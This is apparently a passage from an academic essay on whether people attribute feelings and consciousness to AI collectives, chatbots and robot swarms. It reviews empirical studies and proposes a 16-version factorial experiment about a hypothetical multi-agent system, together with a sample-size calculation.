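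It also matters whether people notice the agents. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) distinguishes the number of agents doing the work from the number of personalities the user sees, and either can change without the other. In the experiment in *From Dyads to Groups* (2026), some participants discussed a distressing problem with "Agent 1" and "Agent 2", but the software produced both agents' replies in one request to a single model. Conversely, *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026) describes earlier work in which three robots spoke at the same time in one voice and said "we are", and participants thought a single identity controlled all three.

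In version (c), the single voice might lead people to forget the 10,000 agents behind it. They would then see only one mind, so a ban on minds made of minds couldn't affect their judgment. A higher distress rating in version (c) could therefore mean either that the face triggered the category AGENT or that it hid the members.

### Machines that talk about their feelings

Chatbots complicate the comparison because they respond to people and can say they are sad or delighted, but have no body. The embodiment account predicts that what they say should make little difference to whether people attribute feelings to them. On the functional-role account, it could matter a good deal, because telling others about a feeling is one of the things feelings make people do.

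Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, asked 123 South Koreans to rate how conscious the chatbot Claude 3 Opus seemed in each of 99 passages from its conversations. Three researchers had scored the passages on eight features, such as fluency, empathy and logical reasoning, and the team used these scores to build a separate statistical model of each participant's ratings. Eighty-two of the models predicted ratings reliably. Among these, self-reflection made a significant difference in 39 and expressed emotion in 35, and both generally raised the ratings. Displayed knowledge made a significant difference in 39 and generally lowered them.

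So words alone can make people more inclined to see consciousness in something with no body or face, which counts against any strict requirement of a body. This fits the functional-role account slightly better than the AGENCY model, because participants only read the passages and nothing responded to them. But a passage about inner states may simply remind readers of consciousness in a way that a passage about geography doesn't.

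The result for knowledge counts against version (a). A collective that delivers only maps shows people nothing but knowledge, so they may think it less likely to have feelings than a collective that delivers nothing.

The South Korean participants were much more open to the idea of a conscious AI than the American surveys suggest. Only 9% called it completely unlikely. But they had just read 99 passages on the subject, and more than 90% had a university degree. Those who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often tended to give higher ratings.

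Live conversation has had less effect than one might expect from the AGENCY model. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited people at places such as fairs, shopping venues and a museum to chat for 15 minutes with Jackie, an AI companion with a humanlike avatar. On a 7-point scale of experience, participants rated AI in general 2.31 on average before the chat and Jackie 2.29 afterwards. For agency, the ratings were 4.24 and 3.92.

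These figures suggest that version (c) would get a low distress rating from anyone with time to think. The face and the replies may still have inclined participants to see feelings. Participants answered a questionnaire, which left time for the high road to operate, and some had read beforehand that Jackie had no mind or emotion. The two ratings also concern different things, so the lack of change between them doesn't measure the chat's effect.

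### Swarms that seem to mean something

The studies closest to version (d) used drones and robots. In *Evaluating the Potential of Drone Swarms in Nonverbal HRI Communication* (2020), most participants saw some intelligence behind even a swarm that moved at random, and one wrote that "they were the predators and I was the prey". *The Socially Invisible Robot* (2018) reports that simulated robots look more like a single group when they move at the same speed along similar paths. Both results support the AGENCY model's assumption that people can see a swarm as a unit with purposes.

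Whether people attribute feelings to such groups is less certain. In *Towards Affective Drone Swarms* (2018), online participants rated the emotions they perceived in drones' movements. One compared a pair of drones to a couple dancing, and the researchers concluded that a swarm needs more drones before people see it as a single entity. People can see happiness in a movement without thinking that the drones are happy, just as they can call a tune sad without thinking that it is suffering.

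*Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026) found that people's choice of robot team depended more on how warm and competent a swarm seemed than on how well it did the task. Warmth here is closer to friendliness than to having feelings, so people might prefer to work with a friendly swarm and still think it ridiculous to say the swarm was in distress.

### An experiment with sixteen versions

The four Lodestars aren't enough to settle the dispute, because none combines two of the important features. A better experiment would use all 16 combinations of four features, each either present or absent, and have each participant read about one.

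| Feature | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| functional role | The error puts all the agents into a shared state that halts other work and keeps returning them to the error until they have fixed it. | A maintenance program fixes the error while the agents carry on. |
| body | All the agents run on computers aboard one faceless ship that does the surveying. Participants see it only at anchor. | The agents run in data centres in several countries and use photographs that other people took. |
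| agent cues | A pair of eyes on a screen turns towards the participant, and a voice answers questions about the map. | The participant reads the same answers in a written log. |
| minded members | Experts agree that each agent finds errors unpleasant. | Experts agree that none of these agents feels anything. |

The setback and the two sentences about Lodestar stay the same throughout. Keeping the setback the same matters because, according to *Mind in the Machine* (2018), people perceive more of a mind in a robot when someone harms it. The voice talks only about the map. If it said it was upset, participants would hear a voice and also learn something about Lodestar's functional role.

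Participants would probably take the expert statements seriously, since expert endorsement raised ratings in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*. But hearing that each agent can feel might persuade them that machines in general can feel, which would raise Lodestar's rating for reasons unrelated to membership. In both versions, the experts should therefore add that they have no opinion about Lodestar as a whole and that some other AI systems have feelings.

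The experiment should measure reluctance about feelings separately from doubts about the collective having any mind:

> reluctance = rating for "believes" − rating for "is distressed"

In the next table, a main effect is the average difference a feature makes across all the other versions. An interaction means the difference depends on whether another feature is present.

| Explanation | What it forecasts |
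|---|---|
| functional-role account | a main effect of role, which lowers reluctance as much without the ship as with it |
| embodiment account, body required | an interaction of role and body, with the shared state lowering reluctance only aboard the ship |
| embodiment account, body merely helps | a main effect of body, which lowers reluctance |
| AGENCY model | a main effect of cues on both ratings, clearest when people answer quickly |
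| ban on minds made of minds | interactions of members with the other features, which raise the distress rating only when the agents feel nothing |
| trade-off that covers feelings | a main effect of members, with a lower distress rating when the agents feel |
| distributive reading | a main effect of members, with a higher distress rating when the agents feel, even if the error changes nothing in Lodestar's work |

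The eight versions without a body are the most informative. If the shared state makes people less reluctant to attribute feelings to the group in those versions, they don't require a body. If it does so only aboard the ship, the functional-role account is at best a partial explanation. But the ship can test only the own-body version. Testing the humanlike-look version would require an android body, and testing the living-tissue version would require computers grown from cells.

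The AGENCY model concerns automatic inclinations, so participants should first accept or reject each sentence as fast as they can, then give considered ratings. If the eyes and the voice affected only the fast answers, the model would be right about the low road, but these cues would explain little about considered ratings like those for Acme.

Interactions take far more participants to detect than main effects do. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of size *d* at the usual .05 level, with equal numbers reading each version, the experiment needs about

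> N = (4 × 2.8 × SD / d)²

participants, where SD is the standard deviation of the ratings. The SD for Acme's joy was 1.7 in the Pittsburgh survey. If distress ratings varied as much, an interaction of half a point would require about 1,450 people, or roughly 90 per version. A main effect of the same size would require only a quarter as many in total. Pauketat and colleagues ran into this problem with Corion. The interaction between autonomy and sentience in their ratings of mind wasn't significant with 741 participants (p = .114), but it was with 1,451 (p = .031).

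Even if the ship had a clear main effect, Phelan's objection that bodies suggest abilities could still apply. So after the ratings, participants should say what they would expect Lodestar to do if the next map also went wrong. If the ship made them expect more caution or more effort to avoid harm, the objection would still stand. If it raised the distress rating without changing their expectations, the result would be much harder for the functional-role account to explain.
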